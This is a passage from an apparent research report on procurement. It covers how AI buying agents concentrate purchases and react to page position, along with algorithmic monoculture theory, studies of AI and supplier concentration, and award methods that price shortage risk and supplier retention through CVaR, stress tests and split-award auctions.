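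Mixing the three companies' models had no clear effect either, though five runs could be too few to detect a modest one. The mixed market's κ of 0.41 was close to the average of the three single-model markets, which suggests that variety in itself added little. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that what a platform displays matters more than which model the agents use. But the model matters more in their results than this conclusion implies, because a market of Claude agents without capacity figures was about as spread out as a market of GPT agents with them.

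### What the freight simulation leaves out

The simulation tests crowding but not resilience. A carrier's reliability affected only its reviews, not whether a load arrived. No carrier broke down, went bankrupt or entered the market. A shipper that concentrated its business therefore risked high prices and full trucks, but not suddenly losing its supplier. A hospital can also learn little from the finding that better information about reliability made no difference, because nobody in the simulation lost anything by ignoring reliability.

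The market was also unusually likely to spread orders among carriers, because even the largest could handle only about 9 per cent of expected daily demand. By contrast, a single plant can make half of the United States' supply of an injectable drug. Hospitals' agents could all choose such a plant for years before it turned an order away, and its competitors would meanwhile receive no overflow to keep them in business.

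Other features of the setup probably exaggerate the crowding. All 50 agents had the same instructions apart from their priorities, while real companies have their own contracts, data and rules. For this reason, Ezaki and colleagues call their first-day result an upper bound.

The simulation did not include human shippers, so it cannot show that AI agents crowd together more than people do. When all the shippers used one fixed formula that scored price, rating, capacity and specialty, and saw all 20 carriers, they found carriers for only 23 per cent of loads. With language models, they found carriers for about 90 per cent. Switching to agents that run on one model could therefore make companies' choices more alike if they now use different scoring rules, but less alike if they already use the same one.

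### What shopping agents choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested agents on consumer goods with looser instructions. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, they built a mock online shop with eight products on each page and told agents to pick a good one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit fitness watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25 per cent of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold.

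A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. Moving it from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over an otherwise identical rival by about 3.4 with Claude, 2.8 with GPT-4.1 and 1.4 with Gemini. Column effects also differed by model, with GPT-4.1 more likely to choose products in the first column and Claude those in the middle two. Telling an agent to ignore position did not reduce these effects much.

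Agents also react more strongly than people to what a shop displays. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products and compared them with 30 people. A lower price made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to choose a product, and a higher rating made them 5 points more likely. The models' reactions to price, ratings, viewing order and persuasive labels such as "best seller" were often three to ten or more times as strong, and some exceeded 90 points.

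These models are now old, and business purchasing differs from shopping for a typical person because a company states its requirements. The models in Allouah and colleagues' tests were good at following stated requirements such as a budget or a brand. Position effects may also weaken when agents have more to compare, since list order had no clear effect in the freight simulation. These effects seem most likely to carry over to small purchases that nobody checks closely and that come with vague instructions.

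An AI agent's strong reaction to price would be new only where the agent replaces a human buyer, because a cost-minimising program already gives the whole order to a supplier that is one cent cheaper. Agents are less strict than such a program. When the price difference was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9 per cent of the time. These errors spread business a little, but they do not direct it towards reliable suppliers.

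Two other findings would probably matter more for companies. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. If many companies' agents ran on one model, an update could move orders between suppliers overnight, and suppliers could not foresee this or plan capacity for it. Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the agents. When Allouah and colleagues let another AI system revise a product's description, the product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average. A supplier could win business this way without becoming cheaper or more reliable.

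### The case that monoculture does little harm

Most of the theory of algorithmic monoculture is about hiring. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, a shared algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than each firm's own staff but makes the same mistakes for every firm. Each firm may sensibly adopt it, even though the firms together would hire better people if each relied on its own staff.

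Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) addresses the objection that people rejected by a shared algorithm will find no job anywhere. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90, though which ten may differ. With a shared algorithm, a candidate who narrowly misses one job is also near the top of the next firm's list.

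That argument applies to suppliers only if their capacity is limited. A worker takes one job, but a supplier with a large enough plant can win every order, and then the number of suppliers left without orders depends on how similar the buyers' choices are. The freight market resembled hiring because its carriers filled up quickly, but suppliers of medicines or chips often don't.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm gathers less information. It loses the benefit of combining independent judgements and tends to favour known candidates over more uncertain ones. In purchasing, this would favour existing suppliers over new ones. Combining many different algorithms into one could solve the problem, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. They also see an advantage in monoculture, because flaws may be easier to find and correct when every decision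 comes from one algorithm.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much a group of firms can lose in a hiring model of this kind. Each firm chooses whether to get its list of candidates from a shared source or a private one. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. When no firm can gain by switching its source, the total value of the hired candidates is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice of sources.

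The proof starts with the candidates whom firms would hire under the best choice of sources. By the time a firm's turn comes, another firm may already have hired its candidate. If the candidates hired this way account for at least half of the total value, the firms' actual hires include at least half of that value. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in candidates who are still available. Each firm could then switch to its best source and on average hire someone at least as good. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

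A loss of half the value is only the worst case. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, 69 per cent of the workers hired are good when two firms screen applicants by the same kind of document, and 73 per cent are good when the firms use different kinds. The guarantee also requires every source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources can violate this condition badly enough, for example through a shared bias towards famous suppliers, the loss has no limit. Like the hiring argument, the model assumes that each candidate works for one firm. It also assumes that nobody stops working after being hired, so the guarantee does not cover what buyers could lose when their common supplier fails.

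### Could AI lead to more suppliers instead?

AI might also spread business more widely. It can search for suppliers, compare their documents and handle routine correspondence, which lowers the cost of managing each one. In the earlier award example, a buyer gave its whole order to B because adding A, which could deliver only 40 units, would have saved $16 on price but cost $20 to manage. If AI cut the management cost to $5, the buyer would use both. But if A could deliver the whole order, the buyer would use only A, however little it cost to manage a second supplier.

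Easier searching could even reduce supplier diversity. Longer lists of carriers made GPT and Gemini agents more alike in their choices, and an agent that can find every supplier in the market is like a shipper with a list of 20 carriers.

Companies that use AI may also form fewer but closer supplier relationships. In research on companies' AI skills described in UCLA Anderson Review, Miao, Tang and colleagues suggest replacing simple transactions with long-term partnerships that include shared systems. A company that connects its systems with a supplier's has a reason to stay with that supplier.

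Studies of Chinese listed companies mostly support the view that AI widens the supplier base. *企业数字技术创新对供应链集中度的影响研究* (邢, 陈 and 郭, 2026) analysed 34,882 annual observations from 2010 to 2022 and found that companies that applied for more digital technology patents bought a smaller share of supplies from their five largest suppliers. The effect is small. Doubling the number of applications plus one is associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in that share.

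Several other studies point the same way:

- Han, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AI applications and supply chain concentration*, measured AI use by analysing the text of annual reports from 2007 to 2021. They attribute the lower concentration partly to stronger bargaining power.
- Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Centralization or diversification?*, found lower concentration among 144 hospitality companies that used more AI.
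- Zhou and Su (2026), in *Research on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the "Lock-in Effect"*, found that AI made companies less tied to their existing suppliers, but only in manufacturing.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the studies draw on overlapping groups of companies over similar years. They also measure AI indirectly, and a company can patent a digital invention or praise AI in its annual report without changing how its purchasing department works. Nearly all of the data predate companies' use of buying agents built on language models.

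It is also unclear whether AI caused the difference. A growing, well-managed company may both invest in technology and add suppliers. 邢 and colleagues adjust for company size, year, industry and province, but not for lasting differences between individual companies. They found the link only among companies with effective internal controls, higher research spending and certain other strengths, which suggests that good management could explain part of it.

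They also used an instrumental variable, as Galdin did for drug production. Their instrument was whether a company was in a city that the government had chosen for its "Broadband China" programme. Such cities should produce more digital patents for reasons unrelated to any one company. But fast internet also helps companies find suppliers online, so the instrument may affect concentration even without patents. A more convincing study would follow companies before and after they gave a specific purchasing tool to some of their departments but not to others.

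Qi, Qi and Jing (2025) found the opposite in *人工智能技术对无人机企业供应链韧性的影响*, which examined 811 annual observations of listed companies in China's drone industry from 2016 to 2022. Companies that invested more in AI bought a larger share of their supplies from their top five suppliers. AI investment one standard deviation higher was associated with a share about 1.5 percentage points higher. Qi and colleagues argue that AI makes supply chains more resilient partly by concentrating them.

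Their evidence on cause is even weaker. To rule out other explanations, they used each company's AI investment two years earlier as an instrument. That figure predicts current investment almost perfectly, so any lasting difference between companies affects both. They also count high customer concentration as a sign of strength in their resilience index, so its benefit is partly built into the result. The index does not include supplier concentration. The drone industry may still be a real exception, since makers of specialised products can gain more from close cooperation with a few suppliers.

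Even if AI does reduce concentration, that may not be good for a company. Sun, Wan and colleagues, in *Uncovering the Interactions Between the Enterprise AI Transformation, Supply Chain Concentration*, found that AI lowered concentration, but also that more concentrated companies had a greater capacity to take risks. None of these studies reports whether companies share suppliers. If every company added the same new supplier, each company's top-five share could fall while the market as a whole became more dependent on that supplier.

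## How can the risk of a shortage enter the award calculation?

An award calculation that minimises price leaves out the chance that a supplier fails to deliver. In the earlier example, where a buyer needs 100 units, the cheapest award gives all of them to supplier A for $1,020, while an equal split between A and B costs $1,060. Whether the extra $40 is worth paying depends on how often the suppliers fail, how much a missing unit costs, and what the remaining supplier can do when the other stops delivering.

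Suppose A and B each have a 5 per cent chance of delivering nothing, and they fail independently. The award calculation can account for this risk in at least five ways.

### Limits on shares

The simplest way to account for the risk of a shortage is to add a rule to the award calculation, such as requiring at least two winners (W ≥ 2) and limiting each to 70 per cent of the order (qᵢ ≤ 0.7 × D). The buyer needs no data besides the bids.

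*Real-time large-scale supplier order assignments across two-tiers of a supply chain* (Chauhan, Mak and colleagues, 2022) describes an unnamed engine maker that buys every part from two machining firms. Two of the paper's six researchers worked for Rolls-Royce. The machining firms must also get every forging, the rough piece of metal that they machine, from two suppliers. The company prefers to split orders 70:30 because a 50:50 split costs more and a 90:10 split might not give the smaller supplier enough work to justify production. Because the two-supplier rule also covers forgings, it gives some protection if a forging supplier fails.

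The researchers' test problem had 70 suppliers, 5,000 items and 7.2 million variables, and an exact method solved it in about 41 minutes. Purchasing managers had previously divided the orders by hand. For a sourcing event worth about $1 billion, the company used the part of the model that assigns forgings, and it estimated savings of more than 10 per cent. The savings are uncertain because there was no comparison with earlier events. Still, the case shows that optimising software can handle dual sourcing on a large scale.

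A share rule ignores how likely suppliers are to fail, and Chauhan and colleagues leave disruption risk to future work. In the A and B example, buying only from A carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 units, so the average shortage is 5 units. With an equal split, there is a 9.5 per cent chance of losing 50 units and a 0.25 per cent chance of losing all 100. The average shortage is still 5 units if the surviving supplier cannot supply more. The split costs the buyer an extra $40 and makes losing all 100 units much less likely, but it almost doubles the chance of some shortage.

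### A penalty on concentration

The buyer can instead add a penalty for concentration to the objective:

award cost + λ × HHI

Here the HHI covers only this purchase, and λ is the amount the buyer would pay to lower it by one point. Unlike a fixed cap, the penalty lets the software accept more concentration when spreading the order would be expensive. The result depends heavily on λ.

| λ, in cents per HHI point | Cheapest award including the penalty |
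|---|---|
| 0.5 | A 100 |
| 1 | A 60, B 40 |
| 2.5 | A 42, B 34, C 24 |

The buyer cannot tell from the bids which of these weights is right. The HHI also has no direct connection to shortages. Splitting the award equally between two suppliers halves the HHI from 10,000 to 5,000, but the average shortage stays at 5 units if neither supplier can expand. In Galdin's simulation of injectable drugs, the policy that reduced shortages most also made supply more concentrated.

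Counting plants or regions instead of companies would make the penalty more useful, but the buyer has to know where its suppliers produce.

### The expected cost of a shortage

A more direct method puts a price on missing units. The buyer lists scenarios, such as "A fails and B delivers", and minimises:

award cost + v × (π₁z₁ + π₂z₂ + … + πₛzₛ)

Each scenario has a probability π and a number of missing units z. The value v is what one missing unit costs the buyer, minus the purchase price the buyer saves. The calculation stays linear if the software treats z as a variable that must be at least zero and at least D minus the units delivered.

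A and B could each produce all 100 units if they had planned to, but might not manage it at short notice. Suppose that the survivor can reach 80 units. If one supplier fails, 20 units are missing, and the average shortage falls to:

0.095 × 20 + 0.0025 × 100 = 2.15 units

The split then avoids 2.85 missing units on average, so the extra $40 pays once a missing unit costs about $14.

Now suppose that both suppliers depend on one plant that fails with a probability of 4 per cent, and that each also has a 1 per cent chance of failing by itself. Each supplier still fails about 5 per cent of the time, so its own delivery record would look the same. But the split now avoids only 0.57 missing units on average, so the second supplier is worth using only if a missing unit costs more than about $70.

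| Award | Extra cost | Average shortage | Average shortage in the worst 5% of cases | Split pays on average if a missing unit costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $0 | 5 units | 100 units | |
| A and B, survivor cannot expand | $40 | 5 units | 52.5 units | never |
| A and B, survivor reaches 80 units | $40 | 2.15 units | 24 units | $14 |
| The same, but with a shared plant | $40 | 4.39 units | 84 units | $70 |

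All three splits have two suppliers, the same shares and the same HHI. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor substitute for knowing whether they have spare capacity and whether they fail independently.

Spare capacity is also easy to model badly. If the software assumes that B can always reach 80 units, it will favour the impractical 99-to-1 split from the earlier example, which is cheaper than an equal split and appears safer. The calculation must therefore link each supplier's spare capacity to the business it wins, or the buyer must require the supplier to reserve capacity by contract.

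If each supplier either delivers or fails, the number of scenarios doubles with every supplier added. Two suppliers give four scenarios and 20 give more than a million, so large buyers have to work with a sample of scenarios or ignore very unlikely ones.

Independent second suppliers may not be enough for a complex product either. If a product needs 1,000 parts and each has two suppliers with a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that every part has at least one working supplier is only about 8 per cent. With three suppliers for each part, it is 88 per cent. Papachristou and Rahimian (2023) prove a more general version in *Production Networks Resilience*. In some types of production network, such as trees in which many raw materials lead to one specialised product, the failure rate the network can withstand approaches zero as the number of products grows, even if each product has several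 independent suppliers. An award calculation that considers each part separately would leave out this combined risk.

### The worst 5 per cent of cases

A certain loss of 5 units and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 units have the same average shortage, but a hospital could probably cope with the first and not the second. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5 per cent. It comes from finance, but Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) note in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* that it can also be used elsewhere.

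Their method finds the CVaR of the shortage by choosing a threshold h that makes this sum as small as possible:

CVaR = h + (π₁w₁ + π₂w₂ + … + πₛwₛ) ÷ 0.05

In each scenario, w is the part of the shortage above h, so it must be at least z − h and at least zero. All of these conditions are linear, so ordinary sourcing software can handle them with one extra variable per scenario. *Bi-objective facility location under uncertainty with an application in last-mile disaster relief* (2020) uses the same form.

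For the independent split in which the survivor reaches 80 units, the best threshold is h = 20. The shortage exceeds this threshold only if both suppliers fail, which has a probability of 0.25 per cent, and it then does so by 80 units. The CVaR is therefore 20 + 0.0025 × 80 ÷ 0.05 = 24 units.

The worst 5 per cent of cases here consists of the 0.25 per cent in which both suppliers fail and 4.75 percentage points of the 9.5 per cent in which only one fails. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that CVaR may have to split a scenario's probability in this way.

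Value at risk, an alternative to CVaR, is the smallest loss that the buyer has a given probability of not exceeding. At 95 per cent, it is 20 units for the split and zero for A alone, because A delivers in exactly 95 per cent of cases. A buyer that minimised value at risk would therefore choose A alone and overlook the 5 per cent chance of receiving nothing.

A buyer can add a weighted CVaR term to the objective or set a limit on the CVaR. Of the four awards in the table, only the independent split with spare capacity would meet a limit of 30 units. Even without spare capacity, the independent split cuts the CVaR from 100 to 52.5 units for the $40 that the share rule costs, while the average shortage stays the same.

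The main weakness is that the result depends on rare events, which the buyer knows least about. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR may perform relatively poorly if the model describes extreme losses badly. In the example, a buyer that does not know about the shared plant underestimates the average shortage by half. Its error in CVaR is larger, since its estimate of 24 units is less than a third of the true figure.

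### Stress tests without probabilities

A stress test asks what would happen if a site stopped, without asking how likely that is. David Simchi-Levi, a researcher at MIT, proposed a version in 2012 that compares two periods. The time to recover is how long a site needs to return to full operation. The time to survive is how long the buyer can meet all its demand after the site stops:

time to survive = stock ÷ (monthly need − monthly supply that remains)

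Suppose the 100 units are one month's need and the buyer has 50 units in stock. If A supplies everything and stops, the stock lasts half a month. If A and B share the order and B can increase its output to 80 units a month when A stops, the stock covers the remaining shortfall of 20 units a month for two and a half months. If A takes two months to recover, a buyer relying on A alone ends up 150 units short, a shortage that sharing the order would have prevented. But if both suppliers depend on the same plant and that plant stops, the stock again lasts only half a month.

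Supply Chain Dive reports the rule that the time to survive should be longer than the time to recover at every site. A buyer could make this a constraint on the award. With a recovery time of two months, the buyer would need 200 units of stock if it relied on A alone, but only 40 if it split the order between independent suppliers. If it repeats the purchase every month, the second supplier costs $480 a year. Holding the other 160 units in stock instead would cost $320 a year, if storage and capital cost 20 per cent of the goods' value. The extra stock would also protect the buyer if A and B share a plant.

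*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* describes how Ford used the method on its existing suppliers. Ford had about 1,400 direct suppliers with 4,400 sites, and its managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of all of them would take two or three years. The results would have been out of date by then.

The new software simulated losing one site at a time for as long as that site would take to recover. It then used a linear program to find Ford's best response, which could include moving stock, using other suppliers and choosing which plants to stop. The site's impact was the loss that remained, in vehicles or profit. Of 4,534 sites tested, 2,773 had no impact and 408 had a very high one. A two-week stop at one of the newly identified high-impact sites could cost Ford up to $2.5 billion in revenue.

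The impact was not correlated with how much Ford spent at a site. For example, one cheap sensor could stop the production of many vehicles, but the purchasing department had paid it little attention. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed hardly any risk. These findings are evidence from a real company for what the earlier one-dollar chip example suggested, although the published results use disguised data.

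Even with the test, such parts are not easy to protect. Extra stock may conflict with just-in-time production, and a buyer that spends little with a supplier has little power to demand a second plant. A few manufacturers often dominate the market for cheap, high-volume parts, so there may be no good second source. The researchers suggest redesigning products to use standard components. Ford could then buy more of each component from the same supplier, which would give it enough influence to demand a second site.

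Recovery times are the weakest data in the test because they come mostly from suppliers, who may be too optimistic. The time to survive depends on stock and alternative supply, which a buyer can check more easily, so the Ford team calculated it first. If a site's time to survive is far longer than its stated recovery time, an error in the recovery time matters little. If the time to survive is short, the buyer should question the supplier closely.

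Gao, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2019), in *Disruption Risk Mitigation in Supply Chains*, acknowledge that the original approach treats recovery times as fixed and stops at most one site at a time. The Ford model can also simulate stopping several sites together, as a test of a flood or an export ban requires, but someone has to think of the combination. Gao and colleagues propose adding probabilities. Without them, a buyer cannot use the test to decide whether to spend money on a site that could cause a large loss once a century or on one that causes a moderate loss every five years.

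### Choosing an award when probabilities are unknown

Robust optimisation also avoids probabilities, but it chooses the award instead of testing it afterwards. The buyer lists the failures it wants to prepare for, and the software chooses the award with the lowest worst-case cost across them. *Robust Facility Location Under Disruptions* applies this in two stages. The model chooses locations before any disruption, then reassigns customers according to which facilities are still working. In sourcing, the buyer would make the award first and place emergency orders after a failure.

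If the buyer prepares for the failure of any one supplier, the worst-case shortage is 100 units with A alone and 50 with an equal split, or 20 with an equal split if the surviving supplier can raise its output to 80 units. If the buyer prepares for two failures, the worst case is 100 units for all of these awards, and the split seems to offer no benefit. This approach does not require the buyer to guess a probability, but the buyer must decide how many simultaneous failures to consider. It must also account for shared plants, because the failure of one can stop two suppliers.

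Buyers that have some idea of the probabilities can use an intermediate approach. Kancs applies a "multiple-priors" model, in which the decision maker considers a range of probabilities and prepares for the least favourable one. This guards against wrong estimates, but can lead buyers to spend a lot preparing for very unlikely events.

### How much does lower risk cost?

Fraunhofer ITWM, a German institute for applied mathematics, has developed software that calculates a range of awards from cheapest to safest without assuming how likely each disruption is. The options include storing critical products and replacing one raw material with another. The institute says a company can greatly reduce its supply risk by accepting costs only a few per cent higher, but it does not give detailed figures to support this. Procter & Gamble uses a version of the software.

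The A and B example shows when such a claim would hold. The split costs 4 per cent more than buying from A alone. If the suppliers are independent and the one still operating can supply 80 units, the split reduces the average shortage by 57 per cent and the CVaR by 76 per cent. With a shared plant, the reductions are only 11 and 15 per cent.

Sawik (2018), in *Selection of a dynamic supply portfolio under delay and disruption risks*, gives figures for a larger problem with invented data. A manufacturer can choose among five suppliers in two regions. Two are reliable but charge 13 to 15 per part, while the other three are less reliable but charge only 9 to 11. Each delivery can arrive on time, arrive up to four periods late, or never arrive, which gives 7,776 scenarios. A disaster can also stop a whole region.

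When the award minimises expected cost, including losses from missing and late parts, it goes to three suppliers and the average cost is 15.47 per part. When it minimises the CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of cases, it goes to all five suppliers and the average cost rises about 2 per cent, to 15.80. Sawik does not report the CVaR of the three-supplier award, so it is unclear how much protection the extra 2 per cent buys.

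Greater caution did not always mean more suppliers. When Sawik minimised the CVaR for the worst 10 per cent of cases, the model chose only the two most reliable suppliers. In a simpler version where every delivery either came very late or never came, this pair had a 96 per cent chance of a cost between 15 and 16 per part, but a 0.5 per cent chance of a cost above 73. With the five suppliers chosen for the worst 5 per cent of cases, the chance of the lowest cost fell to 73 per cent, but costs above 65 became extremely rare. The larger group had small problems more often and severe ones less often, as did the Canadian medicine markets with several makers.

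### Guessed inputs

These calculations require numbers that buyers often don't have. If the chance of failure in the A and B example is 2 per cent instead of 5, a missing unit must cost $34 for the split with spare capacity to be worthwhile. At 10 per cent, $7 is enough. A supplier's own record is little help in estimating this chance, because a supplier with a 5 per cent chance of failing each year has a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without a failure.

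*Facility Location Decisions with Random Disruptions and Imperfect Estimation* finds that underestimating the probability of a disruption raises total costs more than overestimating it. This is a reason to choose an estimate at the high end of the plausible range. However, the result comes from a simplified model of where to place facilities and may not apply to every award.

The assumed cost of a missing part matters just as much. When Sawik set it at 50 or less, the award that minimised expected cost went only to the three cheap, unreliable suppliers. At 100 it went only to the two reliable ones, and the share of demand the manufacturer could expect to meet rose from about 91 to 98 per cent. A buyer can estimate this cost from lost sales or production, though the estimate will be much rougher for a hospital than for a factory. The buyer should then recalculate the award with lower and higher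 values, and gather more data if the chosen suppliers change.

Many buyers use weighted scores instead of estimating losses. In *Resilient Supplier Selection in Logistics 4.0 with Heterogeneous Information*, Hasan, Jiang and colleagues (2019) combine delivery data, graphs and verbal judgements into a score for each supplier's closeness to an ideal one. The buyer can vary the weights on cost and resilience, and a second calculation uses the scores to divide the order. This method can use information that is hard to express as a probability, but the weights are a matter of opinion.

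Suppose supplier A scores 100 for price and 60 for resilience, while supplier B scores 96 and 80. If resilience counts for 10 per cent of the total, A wins by 96 points to 94.4. If it counts for 20 per cent, B wins by 92.8 to 92. The buyer can't tell from either weight how many missing units it would avoid. Scoring each supplier separately also misses risks they share, since two suppliers with excellent scores may depend on the same plant.

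Suppliers have a reason to exaggerate whatever the calculation rewards. A supplier can write an impressive emergency plan, promise a short recovery time or claim spare capacity that it doesn't have. If B says it can reach 80 units but can supply only 50, and A has exaggerated in the same way, the average shortage is 5 units instead of 2.15. The buyer will discover the exaggeration only when one of them fails. It can reduce the problem by inspecting stocks, placing a large trial order at short notice, or writing the promised capacity into the contract and enforcing a penalty if the supplier falls short. American hospitals' purchasing groups seldom enforce such penalties, so they would gain little from adding suppliers' promises to a sourcing algorithm.

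## How can a buyer count the long-term value of keeping several suppliers?

An award calculation usually covers a single purchase, even when it includes the risk of a failed delivery. It leaves out the effect of today's award on the next tender, which will attract fewer bids if losing suppliers have left the market. To count this effect, the buyer has to add up costs over several purchases.

### The same purchase over five years

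In the earlier example, splitting 100 units equally between A and B costs $1,060 instead of $1,020 for A alone, so keeping B costs $40 a year. Suppose that if B wins nothing, it may leave, and A may then raise its price by $1 per unit from the second year. Over five years, without discounting, keeping B costs $200 and the price rise would cost $400. Keeping B therefore saves money on average if the chance of the price rise exceeds one half.

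Strictly, whether the split pays for itself depends on how much it reduces the chance of the price rise. If that chance is 70 per cent without the split and 30 per cent with it, the reduction is only 40 percentage points, which is too small to cover the split's cost.

The result also depends on how far ahead the buyer looks. The split pays over two years only if the chance exceeds 80 per cent, and over ten years only if it exceeds about 44 per cent. It never pays over a single year, so a purchasing department that counts only annual savings will always choose A alone.

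### What it costs to replace a supplier

The example assumes that the buyer cannot replace B. *Split-Award Auctions for Supplier Retention* (Chaturvedi, Beil and Martínez-de-Albéniz, 2014) models a buyer that can replace suppliers, but must first inspect a new supplier's factory and test its products. The buyer auctions the same order repeatedly, and a supplier is less likely to leave if it wins more business. One purchasing manager told the researchers about a supplier to the PC industry that won little business and switched to defence customers.

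In simplified form, the buyer minimises:

award cost + k × (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

Here k is the cost of approving a replacement, and ℓᵢ is the chance that supplier i leaves before the next tender. Suppose ℓᵢ is 40 per cent for a supplier that wins nothing, 10 per cent for one that wins half the order and zero for one that wins everything. If k is $300, buying from A alone costs $1,020 + $120 = $1,140, and the split costs $1,060 + $60 = $1,120. The split is cheaper whenever k is more than $200.

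Splitting the order helps here because the first 50 units do more to keep a supplier than the next 50. If every unit reduced the chance of leaving equally, moving units from A to B would raise A's chance of leaving by as much as it lowered B's. The buyer could estimate how the chance of leaving falls as orders grow by checking past tenders for how often losing suppliers bid again. Sourcing software can approximate that curve with a few straight lines.

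*Split-Award Auctions for Supplier Retention* finds that splitting a contract between suppliers saves the buyer most when the cost of approving a supplier is moderate. If approval costs almost nothing, the buyer can easily replace suppliers that leave. If it is very expensive, the buyer does best to approve only one supplier in the first place. The savings are modest, at most about 4 per cent in the paper's numerical example.

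However, the model assumes that suppliers always deliver and that the buyer can always find new ones to approve. It therefore understates the value of a second supplier for products such as injectable medicines. It also assumes that suppliers' relative costs change between tenders. If the same supplier stays cheapest, the best choice in the model is to give it a long contract, which would leave the buyer dependent on it.

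### Does a guaranteed second prize weaken competition?

The $40 in the example is too low if suppliers bid less aggressively once they know that the runner-up also wins business. Perry and Sákovics (2004), in *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts*, calculate this effect for a buyer that auctions a large contract and then a smaller one, which must go to a different supplier. In each auction the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid as its price. The expected price per unit is:

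c₂ + 2s × (c₃ − c₂)

On average, the suppliers' second-lowest cost is c₂ and their third-lowest is c₃. The smaller contract's share of the order is s. With a single contract, the price would be c₂.

Suppose a buyer needs 100 units, and suppliers A, B and C have costs of $10.00, $10.40 and $10.90 per unit. A single contract goes to A at B's cost, for $1,040. If the buyer sets aside 30 units for a second contract, B wins it at C's cost and makes a profit of $15. Because B can earn that $15 by losing the larger contract, it will bid for the larger contract only if it would earn at least $15 there. This adds $15 to what the buyer pays A for the larger contract. The buyer pays $1,070 in total, which is $30 more than under a single contract, or twice B's profit.

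If less competitive bidding added $30 a year to the $40 in the five-year example, keeping B would cost $350 over the five years and would be worthwhile only if the chance of the price rise exceeded 87.5 per cent.

This objection holds if the number of bidders stays the same, but a second contract can lower the price if it attracts or keeps a bidder. Suppose two suppliers compete, and each one's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $9 and $12. The expected price with a single contract is $11. If a second contract for 20 per cent of the order leads a third supplier to bid, the expected price falls to $10.80. In this example, the second contract lowers the price only if it is smaller than a third of the order, and an equal split would raise the price to $11.25. The buyer also needs at least three bidders, because two suppliers that are each sure of a contract have much less reason to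 compete.

Tacit cooperation is a greater danger when there are only two suppliers. *Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992) studies auctions in which each supplier names one price for the whole order and another for a share of it. The buyer splits the order only if both suppliers ask a reasonable price for their shares. Either can therefore prevent a split by asking too much, so their bids become implicitly coordinated. But *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) finds that a buyer may still prefer this format because it affects suppliers' earlier investments.

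Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009), in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, show that the buyer and both suppliers can gain from splitting an order if producing all of it is disproportionately expensive for some suppliers. They also find a reason for the buyer to hide how much it values a second supplier. If both suppliers know that the buyer would pay $40 extra for a split, each can add $40 to its price for a share, so the buyer pays $80 more. A buyer whose software penalises concentration should therefore probably not publish the weight of the penalty. It can also set a maximum price for each share.

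Anton and colleagues obtained the bids for three years of an American missile purchase. One bidder had developed the missile and transferred the technology to the other. Prices in the table are in millions of 2005 dollars.

| Year | Developer's share | Price paid | Cheapest offer for the whole order | Extra cost of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 500 | 404 | 24% |
| 2 | 66% | 548 | 480 | 14% |
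| 3 | 43% | 428 | 382 | 12% |

Officials suspected that the suppliers were gaming the auction, and Anton and colleagues find the bids consistent with this. Once the suppliers saw that the buyer would pay extra to split the contract between them, both had a reason to raise their prices.

But the second supplier also became a much stronger competitor. Its offer for the whole order was 30 per cent above the developer's in the first year and slightly below it in the third. The price paid per missile fell by more than a third, although costs would have fallen anyway as the suppliers gained experience. The data can't show what the developer would have charged without a rival.

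In *Split-Award Auctions*, Chaturvedi, Katok and Beil (2019) tested the effect of splitting a contract among suppliers. Their 560 participants, mostly master's students, played suppliers for money. Four suppliers competed in each auction, with random costs between 0 and 100 per unit. In sealed-bid auctions, the buyer paid an average of 32.89 per unit when one supplier won the whole contract, 42.79 with an 80–15–5 split and 50.87 with a 50–50 split.

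The 50–50 split cost 55 per cent more, mainly because the suppliers' costs differed so much. If costs ranged only from $9 to $12, the same split would add about 54 cents to a price of $10, or roughly 5 per cent. An 80–15–5 split would add about 3 per cent and give business to one more supplier, although a 5 per cent share may be too small to keep that supplier.

The experiment also produced an exception when most suppliers had either very low or very high costs. In that case, dividing the order among four suppliers (two large shares and two small ones) cost slightly less than dividing it equally among three. A low-cost supplier had to compete for one of the large shares, whereas with three equal shares it only had to avoid coming last.

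A buyer of printed labels used a similar method. It chose three printers for three years, guaranteed each around 20 per cent of every order, and let them compete for larger shares. Splits such as 50–30–20 kept all three in business while still giving them a reason to bid low.

### What total cost of ownership leaves out

The indirect costs in a total cost of ownership include freight, inspection, defects, storage and disposal. Suppose these add 55 cents per unit to A's price of $10.00 and 10 cents to B's price of $10.40. A's total is then $10.55 and B's is $10.50, so B is cheaper despite its higher price.

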